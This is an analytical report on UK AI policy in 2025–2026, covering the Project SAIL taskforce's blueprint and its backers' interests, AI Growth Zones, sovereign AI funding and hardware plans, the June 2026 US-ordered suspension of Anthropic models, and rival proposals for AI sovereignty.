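# The Project SAIL taskforce's blueprint for UK AI leadership

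## Who wrote the blueprint and why

Project Sovereign AI Leadership (SAIL) is a British industry taskforce. In October 2026 it published a report with ten recommendations for making the UK a leader in artificial intelligence. The report's central claim is that AI could give the British economy a £75 billion boost by 2035 if the country adopts it fast enough. To achieve this, the taskforce wants government, business, regions and citizens to agree a "Prosperity Compact" within 12 months, by October 2027, as Woollacott (2026) reported in *A big tech taskforce has unveiled a blueprint for UK AI leadership* for the trade site IT Pro.

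The taskforce's chair is Steve Rigby, chief executive of Rigby Group, a family company whose best-known business, SCC, sells computer equipment and IT services. Rigby said that reaching the £75 billion "requires genuine mobilization of the entire nation", and that the taskforce wanted "high-impact actions", not "another strategy document". Senior executives at Microsoft, Cisco, BT and Nscale, a young British company that builds data centres for AI, backed the call to action. Woollacott describes them as backers, which implies less involvement than membership of the taskforce, so there is little basis for treating the report as the four companies' joint work.

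Rigby had set out much of the reasoning a month before. In an article for the newspaper City AM, *Closing the AI skills gap is an £80 billion opportunity*, Rigby (2026) complained that public discussion of AI dwells on cyberattacks and superintelligence and neglects what the technology could do for British businesses. Rigby put worldwide AI investment at 3.5% of global GDP, one and a half times the share invested in railways at the peak of their construction, and warned that British companies could fall behind as that money opens up new opportunities. Rigby singled out skills as the obstacle. The £80 billion in the title comes from a report by the Learning and Work Institute, a think tank, and the Rigby Foundation, a charity that Rigby also chairs. Within about a month, Rigby had put forward two large estimates of what AI could do for the economy by 2035, one through the charity and one through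 the taskforce.

### Compute, data centres and adoption

*Compute* is the processing power used to train and run AI models, and most of it comes from specialised chips. Training is the long calculation that produces a model. Running the model, called inference, is the much smaller calculation that happens each time somebody asks it a question. Zenith, a machine at Cambridge, is an example of publicly funded compute. According to the University of Bristol's *UK Sovereign AI*, it cost £36 million, has roughly six times the performance of its predecessor, and serves research in areas such as cancer diagnosis and weather forecasting. (Zenith opened alongside a Sovereign AI Innovation Lab, a public-private laboratory that shares the initials SAIL but is not the taskforce.) The state also offers some compute free to researchers, businesses and start-ups through the AI Research Resource, which features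 in the one-year update to the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan*.

A *data centre* is the building that holds the chips and the power supply, cooling and network links they need. The industry usually measures its size in megawatts, the amount of electricity it can draw. Nscale and Microsoft are building a 50-megawatt data centre at Loughton in Essex, which The Next Web's *BT, Nscale, and Nvidia announce UK sovereign AI partnership* describes as the future home of the UK's largest AI supercomputer. Data centres are also the part of AI that the public can see. British Progress' *The new AI taskforce should have one mission*, a think-tank essay that argues for much more compute in Britain, counts this in their favour because the buildings and their supply chain bring visible jobs.

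*AI adoption* is the use of AI by firms and public bodies, as distinct from the development of models. For example, a solicitor's office that uses a chatbot to summarise contracts has adopted AI. The level of adoption in Britain depends heavily on how much use is required to count. Rigby reports that 85% of businesses use AI in some capacity, but only 18% of employers use it extensively, including 25% of large firms and 13% of small ones. These figures can be used to argue either that Britain has embraced AI or that it is failing to, and Rigby's case is based on the gap between the 85% and the 18%.

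Raising AI adoption and building data centres are separate propositions, although Rigby combines them in a statement for the taskforce, promising infrastructure and workforce skills in one sentence. The solicitor's chatbot may well run on chips in Ireland or Virginia. More adoption in Britain needs more compute, but that compute doesn't have to be in Britain, and a country could raise adoption a good deal through training and better management without approving any new data centres. The case for building them at home needs another reason, such as jobs, tax revenue, speed of response or national control.

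### What the backers sell

Nscale has the most direct interest in the infrastructure half of the argument, because its business is AI data centres. The Next Web reported that it raised $2 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $14.6 billion, from investors including Nvidia, Dell, Nokia and the trading firms Citadel and Jane Street. Nvidia had already invested £500 million in September 2025 and described Nscale as a "national champion for the UK". Nvidia also makes the chips that go into Nscale's British sites, so it profits from them as both a shareholder and a supplier. Nscale's board includes Nick Clegg, a former deputy prime minister, and Sheryl Sandberg, formerly of Meta.

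The company has also tied itself closely to the government's plans. In September 2025, alongside a US–UK technology agreement, it became OpenAI's partner in Stargate UK, a plan for AI computing capacity in Britain. Its chief executive, Josh Payne, said then that Nscale showed how Britain could be "makers, not takers" of important technology (Think Digital Partners, *UK and US sign tech prosperity deal worth 31 billion*, 2025).

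Microsoft gains from both halves. It rents out computing power by the hour from its own and its partners' data centres, and it sells office software with a built-in AI assistant. Every British firm that goes from using AI a little to using it extensively is a likely customer for one of these. TechInformed's *US UK 31bn tech prosperity deal raises questions* put Microsoft's investment programme at £22 billion over four years, about 70% of what American technology companies pledged under the September 2025 agreement. An investment of that size gives Microsoft good reason to want quick planning decisions and grid connections.

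BT sells broadband, mobile service and private networks for businesses, and has more recently become interested in AI data centres. In April 2026 it agreed that Nscale would build up to 14 megawatts of AI capacity across three existing BT sites, with BT providing the infrastructure and connectivity, according to Capacity's *How a BT, Nscale partnership plans to advance UK AI sovereignty* (2026). That is only a little over a quarter of Loughton's size, but the deal gives BT a new use for property it already has. Two months later BT joined HSBC, BAE and others in backing Lumen Sovereign, an AI model that the British company Cosine plans to train on the Isambard-AI supercomputer, according to Constantin's *Cosine rallies UK giants to build a sovereign AI model* (2026).

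Cisco makes the switches and routers that carry data inside data centres and offices, along with security software. It would sell more if either data centres or AI use expanded. Its public role in Britain has mostly concerned AI adoption. A UK government press release, *Government to partner with tech companies, trade unions and industry leaders*, lists Cisco and IBM among the businesses that aim to help with AI training and to give smaller firms resources for trying the technology. It also set out more than £200 million of public support for companies that adopt AI, some of which will presumably go to suppliers of equipment and software. The chair's own company also sells IT to other organisations, so it benefits when they upgrade.

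None of this is improper or hidden. These companies know what a grid connection costs and what their customers ask for, and a taskforce on AI infrastructure would be worse informed without them. But their support is weak evidence that the recommendations are right, since they would have reason to give it even if the recommendations were wrong. Their support also does not amount to four independent opinions, because three of the four backers are already in business together on the kind of project the taskforce wants more of. Nscale is building with Microsoft at Loughton and with BT at three other sites.

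### What "sovereign" means

The taskforce's name refers to *AI sovereignty*, the hardest of the basic terms to define. It is roughly a country's ability to obtain, run and govern the AI it depends on. *Navigating AI Sovereignty* (2025), from ai@cam at the University of Cambridge, defines it as a country's ability to build, control and regulate AI in line with its own aims. That covers both control of physical infrastructure and influence through regulation and security work, and a country might be strong in one but weak in the other.

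Researchers at the House of Lords Library found little agreement on what digital sovereignty looks like or what it is supposed to achieve. The accounts they reviewed do share a concern with a state's capacity to govern, on its own terms, the rules, standards, infrastructure and data flows behind its digital economy. They also cite the consultancy Public Digital, which emphasises agency, the ability to make a "deliberate decision" instead of having circumstances force one. On that view, a government that buys American cloud services keeps its sovereignty if it has weighed the alternatives, but loses some if it has none. Britain's AI minister has also taken a fairly relaxed line, saying, according to the University of Bristol, that sovereignty does not mean owning every layer of the technology.

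Whether the Loughton site counts as sovereign depends on the definition. It is in Essex, under British law, and its developer, Nscale, is British, but Nscale's partner there is Microsoft, and much of Nscale's capital and the chips it relies on come from abroad. The site largely meets a definition that requires the country to be able to regulate the facility, inspect it and direct its use in an emergency, but falls well short of one that requires that no foreign company or government be able to interrupt or look into what happens there.

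The second worry has a legal basis in the CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law that lets American authorities order American companies to hand over data they control, wherever it is stored. Keeping British data in Britain does not by itself prevent this if the operator is subject to US courts. The House of Lords Library discusses this concern and lists Microsoft among the firms that now sell "sovereign" cloud services. A former government data officer, quoted by TechInformed, made a broader objection when the September 2025 investments were announced, warning that Britain was in danger of "laying the foundations of other countries' successful technologies".

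The choice of definition has commercial consequences for the blueprint's backers. Microsoft and Cisco are American, so a strict test of ownership would count against both, and they have an obvious reason to prefer the looser definition, which treats sovereignty as a matter of capacity and choice. BT and Nscale could do well under either, although a very strict test would count against the Nvidia chips in Nscale's buildings. The looser definition may still be the better one, because very few countries could make every layer themselves, but it also suits these companies.

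### What remains unknown about the taskforce

A search found no founding date for Project SAIL, full list of its members, statement of who paid for its work or account of how it gathered evidence, though the taskforce has not necessarily kept these secret. If the backers paid for the report, their endorsement of it would count for even less. It would also help to know whether councils, trade unions or people living near proposed data centres had any say in drafting the compact, because it is supposed to bind regions and citizens as well as business and government.

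Project SAIL's blueprint can be compared with *The Adoption Decade* (2026), another business taskforce's report on AI adoption. The Confederation of British Industry (CBI), the employers' organisation, produced it with the consultancy Oliver Wyman. The report lets readers see who contributed, naming the taskforce's member organisations, including BT, and crediting a CBI technology committee, a working group on data protection, a panel of AI experts from civil society, and government representatives who took part throughout. The CBI still has an interest in the subject, since its members want AI adoption to be cheaper and easier.

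The Project SAIL taskforce is also easy to confuse with the Prime Minister's AI Taskforce, a government body with far more power. That taskforce dates from July 2026 and is chaired by Lord Vallance, a former chief scientific adviser. It sits in the Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, and its job is to direct and carry out the government's AI strategy, including the use of AI across the public sector, according to the UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government*. Project SAIL can only make recommendations. Ministers, who already had their own AI strategy, will decide on any of its ten recommendations that need public money or a change in the law.

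## Government AI policy from January 2025 to July 2026

The government's strategy began with the AI Opportunities Action Plan, a list of 50 recommendations. Keir Starmer, then prime minister, launched it in January 2025 with help from the technology investor Matt Clifford. Starmer promised to "mainline AI into the veins" of the economy, according to City AM's *‘Ambition and delivery are not aligned’* (2026). The recommendations covered the inputs AI needs (compute, data, skilled people and workable regulation), AI use in public services and businesses, and support for British AI companies. Infrastructure and adoption, the two halves of Project SAIL's case, were thus government policy 21 months before the taskforce reported.

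The promise on public compute is the easiest to measure. Ministers committed £2 billion to raise it twentyfold by 2030. UK government figures put capacity at 2 exaFLOPs (2 billion billion calculations a second) in 2024 and 21 in 2025, with a target of 420 for 2030. The target is twenty times the 2025 level, so the government is evidently measuring from that year and excluding the tenfold increase during 2025, when the Isambard-AI supercomputer opened in Bristol.

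On 29 January 2026 the UK government reported that it had met 38 of the 50 commitments. It also said that AI was assisting with a third of NHS chest X-rays, or 2.4 million scans, and that companies working with the government had delivered a million free AI courses towards a goal of training 10 million workers by 2030. According to the report, the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, had grown to more than 100 researchers and had tested 30 models.

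Other items on the list were at an earlier stage. The government had designated five AI Growth Zones, but still had to bring them "from designation to delivery". It had set aside up to £500 million for British AI companies and spent little of it. It had only planned tenders and school trials for AI tutoring tools that could help up to 450,000 poorer pupils. Ministers had issued a call for evidence on the AI Growth Lab, a scheme to let firms try out products that current regulation holds back.

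Regulation was a weak area. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) found that the government had met only half of the recommendations on it, and graded the overall result "a solid C; perhaps even a B minus". Feng Li, a professor at Bayes Business School, made a broader criticism in *The AI Action Plan and Britain’s Narrowing Path for Sustained Growth*: "If success were measured by activity, Britain would be leading the world." This seems fair, because a count of completed actions gives a new fund the same weight as a working supercomputer, and completing either doesn't show that British firms have become more productive.

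### AI Growth Zones

The Growth Zones have more private money attached than any other part of the Action Plan. In these areas, the government tries to make it faster, and sometimes cheaper, to build very large data centres. *Data centres* (Clark, Woodhouse and colleagues, 2026), a briefing for MPs, describes them as places able to support more than 500 megawatts, ten times the size of the Loughton site. Britain has about 2,000 megawatts of data centre capacity, and the government estimates it will need 6,000 by 2030.

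Councils, regional authorities and companies can apply for an AI Growth Zone, but residents cannot. The government had received more than 200 expressions of interest by April 2025, when it opened formal selection. It had already chosen Culham in Oxfordshire as the first site, and four more zones followed in the North East, Lanarkshire, North Wales and South Wales. Applications remain open indefinitely.

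*Delivering AI Growth Zones*, the UK government's November 2025 policy paper, identified grid connections as the biggest obstacle facing AI Growth Zones. Far more projects are waiting for a connection than the grid can serve, and some are speculative, with developers holding a place for a data centre they may never build. The government proposed to remove these projects from the queue and give zones priority for the freed capacity. It also wanted to reserve capacity at particular connection points and let developers build their own high-voltage lines and substations where that would be quicker. Officials hoped that these measures, together with planning changes, would cut the wait for power by up to five years. In July 2026, however, British Progress said the effort to remove speculative applications was still stuck in consultation.

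Some zones will also get cheaper electricity. Scottish wind farms sometimes generate more than the grid can carry south, which costs the system money. A data centre close to the wind farms can use the surplus, so the government plans to pass on the saving from April 2027 as a discount of up to £24 per megawatt-hour in Scotland, £16 in Cumbria and £14 in the North East. A 500-megawatt data centre in Scotland running at full capacity all year would use 4.38 million megawatt-hours and save £105 million. The government estimates a maximum saving of £80 million, which implies that it expects such a site to use about three-quarters of its capacity on average. At the same rate of use, the North East discount would be worth about £47 million.

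Developers must next get planning permission for data centres. In November 2025 the government promised a £4.5 million team of specialists to help councils with applications, and said that ministers would decide some cases themselves. It has since changed national policy in England so that councils must give substantial weight to the national need for data centres, as Clark and colleagues explain. Developers can also opt into the system for nationally significant infrastructure, in which a minister decides instead of the council.

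Finally, the package gives each zone's host area up to £5 million at first for local AI adoption, research and start-ups. English councils also keep more of their *business rates*, the tax on non-domestic property, and over time this could be worth far more than the grant.

Most English councils keep 50% of the growth in business rates income from a new building, less a levy, as the local government minister explained in *Business Rates* (McGovern, 2026). The government periodically resets the system and redistributes the accumulated growth between councils according to need, as it did in April 2026. In a Growth Zone, councils keep 100% of the growth for 25 years. Regulations made in 2025 used the same legal method to give a 100% share to six designated areas, mostly in the East Midlands and the North East.

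Suppose a finished data centre adds £8 million a year to a council's business rates, within the £5 million to £10 million the government expects per site. Under the ordinary rules, the council would keep £4 million, less any levy, until the next reset, and central government would take the other £4 million. In a Growth Zone, the council keeps all £8 million. If the 25 years run from April 2027 and the data centre opens in April 2030, the council receives £176 million over the remaining 22 years, ignoring inflation. The ordinary 50% share would bring in £88 million over the same period, and only if there were no reset.

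Part of the host council's gain comes from central government, which gives up its half, and from other councils, which lose their chance of a share at the next reset. Nobody is worse off if the data centre would not have come to England without the zone, but if it would have come anyway, the policy has moved money from needier areas to whichever council had a suitable site and a substation.

The package also varies a good deal between zones. The planning changes and the business rates offer apply only in England, but three of the five zones are in Scotland and Wales. The electricity discount applies only in the north of Britain, where Cumbria qualifies for a discount but has no zone.

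| Zone | Electricity discount per MWh | English planning changes | Councils keep all rates growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| North East | up to £14 | yes | yes, unless an older scheme applies |
| Oxfordshire | none | yes | yes |
| Lanarkshire | up to £24 | no | no |
| North Wales | none | no | no |
| South Wales | none | no | no |

All five zones can get the £5 million and help with grid connections. The UK government said it would work with the Scottish and Welsh governments on planning, but the two Welsh zones have been offered the least.

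In January 2026 the government credited the zones with £28.2 billion of investment and more than 15,000 jobs. These are mostly commitments and forecasts, as Dods Political Intelligence's *Do AI Growth Zones Deliver Locally?* points out. By September, Lanarkshire had a £300 million financing package to expand one data centre and build another, and South Wales had its first announced commercial commitment to take capacity. Progress elsewhere was patchy. Asked how the 15,000 jobs divided between construction, permanent work and indirect employment, the government replied that it had made no specific assumptions about what the indirect jobs would be or where. Permanent jobs are likely to be few. A £10 billion campus planned at Blyth, in the North East zone, should employ 400 people full time on site, or one for every £25 million invested. (In October 2026 the government added the Data Centre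 Covenant, a voluntary set of tests for developers who want its help.)

### The Sovereign AI Unit

Growth Zones provide buildings and power, mostly for whichever company can afford to use them. The Sovereign AI Unit is meant to ensure that some of the AI companies are British. The government set it up in 2025 inside its science department, with the venture capitalist James Wise as chair, according to the OECD's *UK Sovereign AI Unit* (2026). It has up to £500 million. Since its public launch in April 2026, ministers have usually called it the Sovereign AI Fund.

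The Sovereign AI unit works much like a state-owned venture capital firm. Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, said at its launch that an investment committee chooses which companies to back and that ministers have no say in its choices. The unit invests directly in young companies, and its first investment was in Callosum, which builds AI infrastructure. It also signs "right of first refusal" deals, which let it invest when a company next raises money but don't oblige it to. Kendall (2026) reported in *Tech Secretary launches Sovereign AI* that the unit had made two direct investments and signed five of these deals by the launch.

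The unit can also offer help that a private investor can't. Companies it works with can use the country's largest public supercomputers for free. Several were already doing this in April, with 30 more in the pipeline, and in June the government doubled the compute available to firms that the fund had backed. One user, Prima Mente, is building biological models for research into Alzheimer's and Parkinson's disease, according to the University of Bristol, which hosts Isambard-AI, one of the supercomputers. The unit can also get visa decisions within one working day, pay for up to ten visas for research staff, and cover the legal fees of a foreign start-up that wants to become a British company.

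Free compute may well matter more than the cash. For a start-up that trains its own models, chips are one of the largest expenses, and a grant of supercomputer time covers it without the founders giving up shares. The cash is modest by industry standards. Nscale's latest funding round was about three times the unit's entire budget, and OLIX, a chip designer backed by the unit, raised $220 million in one round. The unit's £500 million can help a few dozen companies get started, but it is too little to bring even one of them to the scale of the leading American laboratories.

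### The £1.1 billion hardware plan

On 8 June 2026, Starmer opened the London Tech Week conference with a commitment to buy about £400 million of specialist AI chips, and Kendall launched a £1.1 billion AI Hardware Plan there the same day. The two sums overlap because the chips are for a new national AI supercomputer, whose £750 million budget is the largest item in the plan. The UK government's *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026) does not itemise the £1.1 billion total, but the items with stated costs add up to it.

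| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| National AI supercomputer, including £400 million for specialised chips | £750 million |
| British Business Bank money for a hardware venture fund | up to £150 million |
| AI hardware innovation | £120 million |
| Semiconductor and AI hardware skills | £80 million |
| Hardware security research | £18 million |
| Total | about £1.118 billion |

The £1.1 billion therefore already includes the £400 million. The plan's £750 million is separate from the £750 million that the government is spending on a supercomputer in Edinburgh for climate modelling and similar work. The plan also lists the £500 million Sovereign AI Fund as a source of support for chip companies, but the plan's other spending leaves too little of the £1.1 billion to include the fund.

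At most about £980 million of the £1.1 billion was new money. Ministers had already announced £100 million of the chip purchases, and only £45 million of the £80 million for skills was additional, according to *A decisive shift to power British AI*, the UK government's press release for the launch. The government described the total as "public and private investment", although every item in it seems to come from a public body.

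The first £150 million of the £400 million for chips is an *advance market commitment*, a binding promise to buy a product that nobody yet sells if it meets a specification agreed beforehand. The product is a new kind of inference chip, and the government intended to award the money in summer 2026. Start-ups often lack a customer, and such a promise lets them show investors that they have one. The remaining £250 million is for other specialised chips as their designs mature. The supercomputer is due in 2030.

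Ministers want the supercomputer to use British designs, but they have not guaranteed that it will. Raconteur noted that the government called British firms "well placed to compete" for the £150 million but claimed no advantage for them in the £250 million. If foreign suppliers win most of the contracts, Britain will still have a powerful supercomputer, but the plan will do much less for its chip industry.

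The skills funding also looks small compared with the shortage of workers. The government expects the semiconductor industry, which employs 16,350 people, to be short of 10,400 workers by 2030. Its bursary scheme will support at most 1,200 undergraduates over three years, and another programme will help 500 doctoral students. Even if all of them joined the industry, they would fill about a sixth of the gap.

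### The loss of access in June 2026

Four days after Kendall launched the hardware plan, people in Britain lost access to two of the world's most capable AI models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Andy Hazell, writing for the University of Bristol, reported that the American company Anthropic had switched them off for every customer after an order from the US government, and he called this "the entire case for sovereign AI in a single event".

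According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the US government ordered the company on 12 June to stop any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, from using the two models, and the company complied by disabling them for everybody. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported the next day that a US official had confirmed that the Commerce Department sent the letter containing the order.

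The interruption lasted just under three weeks. On 26 June the US government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a select group of American companies and agencies. It lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and by 1 July Fable 5 was back on general sale worldwide, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Mythos 5, which Anthropic had never offered to the public because of its hacking abilities, was to return to international partners more gradually.

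The practical damage in Britain was probably slight. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 only three days before the order, so few businesses can have depended on it, and the company's other models kept working. The treatment of the AI Security Institute is more worrying. The institute had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, but British Progress reports that it lost access along with everyone else. Britain's close cooperation with Anthropic did not protect it from a decision by the US government. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the London defence institute RUSI, concluded that allied users can lose a leading model overnight if Washington wishes it.

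The government's policies may not help much if this happens again. The US order applied to users by nationality, so British customers would have lost Fable 5 whether it ran on chips in the US or the UK. More data centres in Growth Zones would not have changed that, and a new supercomputer would have helped only with a comparable model to run on it. Alwin Magimay of PA Consulting, quoted in SC Media UK's *Breaking Down The UK Government’s AI Sovereignty Plan*, describes a country in that position as having "operational sovereignty, but not strategic sovereignty".

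Two other approaches address the problem more directly. One is to have a British model to fall back on, which Cosine's Lumen Sovereign, a coding model supported by the Sovereign AI Unit, is meant to provide. It may not match the American models, but a bank or a defence company could keep using it if those became unavailable. The other approach is diplomatic. Researchers at the University of Surrey recommend that governments negotiate access guarantees with each other instead of relying on commercial contracts, which an export order can override.

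### The July 2026 reorganisation

Andy Burnham succeeded Starmer as prime minister in July 2026 and abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology on his first day. The department, which Rishi Sunak had created in 2023, had run nearly everything described so far. Burnham's government argued that its work belonged in the departments where it could have the most direct effect, because technology and innovation are the foundation of all industry and not a separate sector.

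The Sovereign AI Fund and science policy went to the enlarged Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. The team that builds the government's digital services went to the culture department, according to City AM's *‘Phenomenal waste of time’*. AI strategy and the AI Security Institute moved to the new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet. Kanishka Narayan stayed on as AI minister, with a joint post in the Cabinet Office and the business department.

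Critics disliked both the decision and the way Burnham carried it out. The Institute for Government called the 2023 department a rare reorganisation with clear logic behind it, and observed that most of the changes put things back where they had been. Computer Weekly's *Digital downgrade* complained that Narayan attends Cabinet without being a full member and answers to two departments. Times Higher Education's *‘Vital issues’ being missed in post-closure DSIT limbo, say MPs* reported that the Commons science committee wrote to three secretaries of state two weeks after the announcement because it was still unclear where the department's civil servants would go. In September the government had yet to confirm which department would house the unit that delivers the Growth Zones, although developers had been promised a single point of contact.

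Burnham's main addition was the Prime Minister's AI Taskforce, which he launched on 24 July. Lord Vallance chairs it and reports directly to Burnham. Narayan leads the taskforce day to day as minister, and its staff answer to Narayan and to the Cabinet Secretary, the head of the civil service. Ollie Ilott, a founding director of the AI Security Institute, runs it. According to the University of Bristol, Ilott said a month earlier that Britain should be the easiest country in which to deploy overseas models, so the taskforce is unlikely to pursue self-sufficiency.

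The UK government cited the Covid-19 Vaccine Taskforce as a model for its AI Taskforce. British Progress, which welcomed the AI Taskforce, attributes the Vaccine Taskforce's success to measurable targets, a protected budget, fast ministerial approval, influence across several departments and a willingness to fund projects that might fail. At the AI Taskforce's launch, the government said the taskforce would have direct access to the prime minister but did not announce a budget, a numerical target or any power to give orders to other departments. British Progress wants it to have all three, including authority over the energy and housing ministries on matters that delay data centres.

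Without them, Vallance will depend on persuasion and Burnham's support. The taskforce can lead on AI adoption in the public sector. But the business department holds the money for British AI companies, the energy department is responsible for grid policy, and the housing department and local councils are responsible for planning. Having the AI Security Institute nearby may also be less useful than it was in July. In September 2026 Anthropic released its new Mythos 5.1 model without giving the institute its usual chance to test it first, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

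## Rival proposals for AI sovereignty in autumn 2026

Between late September and mid-November 2026, at least five groups of executives, advisers and researchers besides the Project SAIL taskforce made proposals to the government for securing the AI Britain depends on. These ranged from a £20 billion building programme to the appointment of a single official.

In July the Commons science committee found that the government had "no coherent strategic framework" for technology sovereignty and warned that partners could cut Britain off from AI "at the whim" of the moment, according to Information Matters' *The Digital Sovereignty Brief #4* (2026). The committee cited the loss of access to Anthropic's models in June and a similar case in which the US Commerce Department kept OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models from general release for twelve days, until 9 July. In milder terms, the House of Lords Library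 said that Britain has no explicit strategy for digital sovereignty and instead develops its own capabilities in areas such as AI while cooperating with other countries.

### The executives' £20 billion letter

The first and most expensive proposal came in late September, when a group of technology executives wrote an open letter to Burnham and Narayan asking for more than £20 billion for AI infrastructure. Cosine, the company behind the Lumen Sovereign model, coordinated the letter. The signatories included senior figures from BT, Telefónica Tech, Leonardo, HPE, Kainos and Sopra Steria, as Koopman (2026) reported in *'Resilience or reliance'*. The signatories argued that AI had become "strategic national infrastructure", and that a country without its own computing power and models would have to accept decisions made by others.

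The signatories want the money to pay for computing power, electricity supply, data centres and networks for government, defence, universities and strategic industries. They also want changes to planning and energy policy and a fast-track route for urgent government purchases of sovereign AI, according to Woollacott (2026), in *UK tech execs call for £20 billion investment in sovereign AI*. The state would back British models for uses such as cyber security and public services, and ensure that critical infrastructure never relies on a single model. The government would have 90 days, or until late December 2026, to publish a Sovereign AI Capability Plan. It would also agree a ten-year strategy with the other parties to give companies more certainty when investing.

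The signatories envisage the £20 billion as a mixture of public investment, co-investment with private companies, and procurement guarantees, so not all of it would be public spending. With a procurement guarantee, the government promises to buy a certain amount of a service for some years, and a company uses the promise to borrow money for a data centre. The Treasury pays only as it receives the service, but it has to keep paying even if another supplier later offers a better or cheaper one. The cost to taxpayers would therefore depend heavily on the split between the three, which neither Koopman nor Woollacott reports.

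Even so, the letter's proposed £20 billion over five years is far more than anything the government has planned. Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that a minister told the House of Lords in June that Britain was investing £1.6 billion in sovereign AI, counting the £500 million Sovereign AI Fund and the £1.1 billion hardware plan. The proposed sum is more than twelve times that, but less than the £22 billion that Microsoft alone pledged to invest in Britain over four years. A programme of that size could give the state and British companies substantial computing power, but it would not free them from American suppliers.

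Several signatories would be well placed to win the contracts. Cosine already has support from the Sovereign AI Unit, and a fast-track route for buying British models would suit it well. BT has an interest in two of the rival campaigns, since it signed the letter and backs Cosine's model but also supports Project SAIL's blueprint. Many of the other companies have foreign parents (Telefónica is Spanish, Leonardo Italian, HPE American and Sopra Steria French), so like Microsoft and Cisco they have reason to prefer a loose definition of "sovereign". The Belfast software company Kainos also takes the looser view. Its paper *What does Sovereign AI mean in a UK context?* argues that Britain won't make its own AI chips in the foreseeable future and that trying to would be impractical even in the long term. Kainos prefers "assured access" to secure computing power in Britain from a range of suppliers.

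### The Council for Science and Technology's advice

The Council for Science and Technology, which advises the prime minister and Cabinet, wrote to Narayan in July 2026, and its letter became public on 19 October. *AI minister warned UK risks becoming 'high-value AI customer'* (Koopman, 2026) reports that the council feared Britain would become a "high-value AI customer", a country that spends heavily on AI but has little say in how others design it. The council defines sovereignty more as influence than as ownership. According to EconoTimes' *Council for Science and Technology Urges UK AI Sovereignty Plan*, it wants Britain to have enough influence over the development and use of AI to meet its own goals, share in the economic value and withstand pressure.

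The council's plan would begin with a map of the country's AI capabilities. Ministers would use the map to decide where Britain needs its own capability, where it can safely depend on others, and where it has a realistic chance of leading. A local authority that drafts letters with an American chatbot could presumably keep using it, because staff could write the letters themselves if the service stopped. Staff could less easily take over at an intelligence agency that relies on a model to sort intercepted messages. The council also wants one official to coordinate investment decisions, and it wants more investment in skills, research and access to data.

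The council also urged ministers to try out British models in public services, including healthcare and national security, and to set aside time on the national supercomputers for these trials. The Bennett School (2025) at Cambridge had summarised similar advice from ai@cam, which wanted the government to connect public computing power and public-sector users with the development of open-source AI. Such trials could help a young company a great deal, since a hospital is more likely to buy a product that another hospital has used. But they can only show ministers how large the difference in quality is between British and American models. If the British model does the job adequately and the American one does it better, somebody still has to decide how much quality the health service should give up for security.

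Press accounts of the letter mention no budget or deadline, although the council did call for "deliberate and urgent action". By October the letter was partly out of date, because Vallance's AI Taskforce now existed. But the taskforce falls short of what the council recommended because it does not control the money for AI companies. Nine days after the letter appeared, the trade body UKAI made a related complaint that the government's approach was too fragmented, and asked for a single sovereignty plan in the autumn Budget (Woollacott, 2026, *'Britain risks becoming a vassal state' without bold AI sovereignty plans*).

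### The Turing Institute's British model

In November 2026 the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) published a roadmap to 2030 that proposes a British *open-weight* model. CETaS is the security research centre of the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, whose main funder is the government. A model's weights are the billions of numbers it learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model on their own computers. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for download, while companies such as Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models secret and let customers use the models over the internet.

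This difference matters a good deal for sovereignty. When Anthropic switched off Fable 5, customers could no longer run it. A British hospital that had downloaded an open-weight model could have kept using it for as long as it had suitable chips, because no company or government could have switched it off remotely. Engineers can also examine the weights, test the model without the developer's permission and retrain it on their own data.

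The idea predates the roadmap. In July, the Council for Science and Technology suggested that ministers consider an open-source model proposed by the institute. George Williamson, who became the institute's head in 2026 after running the unit that builds gadgets for Britain's spy agencies, made the case again in October. He thought it possible to be ambitious without imitating the leading laboratories. Williamson accepted that the institute cannot match the budgets of the big AI companies but thought it could build smaller, nationally owned models for start-ups to use, as Stan (2026) reported in *UK can’t rely on AI that could be switched off*.

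CETaS had argued in April that future breakthroughs were likely to come from a mixture of techniques, including specialised models and hybrid systems, and not from size alone (Horton, 2026, *UK urged to broaden AI strategy beyond scaling race*). If CETaS is right, a country with good researchers and a modest budget can still do important work. Events in 2026 give this view only limited support. The models whose loss alarmed Parliament came from two of the companies with the largest budgets in the industry, and the loss caused alarm because no model that could be run domestically was as good.

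A British model would also have to compete with free ones. American, French and Chinese developers already publish open-weight models, and a company that downloads one gets the same protection against a switch-off. The British model would need a further advantage, most plausibly trust. A defence ministry may want to know exactly what data a model learned from and who might have tampered with it, which is hard to find out for a model trained in China. Another advantage would be regular updates, because a downloaded foreign model becomes outdated and Britain would depend on its developer for the next version.

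| Proposal | Diagnosis | Main demands | Money | Action wanted by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executives' letter | Britain will depend on infrastructure and decisions elsewhere | Computing power, data centres, electricity, faster procurement, support for British models | At least £20 billion over five years | Plan within 90 days, by late December 2026 |
| Council for Science and Technology | Britain will pay for AI without shaping it | Map of capabilities, one coordinating official, trials of British models | None reported | No date reported |
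| CETaS, Alan Turing Institute | Britain relies on models it can't inspect or control | British open-weight model | Far below a leading AI company's budget | 2030 |
| UKAI | Policy is too fragmented | One sovereignty plan | None reported | Autumn 2026 Budget |

Project SAIL's deadline of October 2027 is later than those of the letter and UKAI. A government with enough money could adopt all of the proposals, but in practice they compete for the same budget. They also rest on different views of how much AI a country has to own.

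### How much of the supply chain to own

AI depends on a chain of suppliers, often called the *stack*. Energy and chips are at the bottom, followed by data centres and models, and the applications people use are at the top. *Programmable Sovereignty* (García-Herrero and Dutta, 2026) points out that if sovereignty requires the ability to build and own the whole stack, only the United States and, to a lesser extent, China can qualify. Every other country depends on one or both of them.

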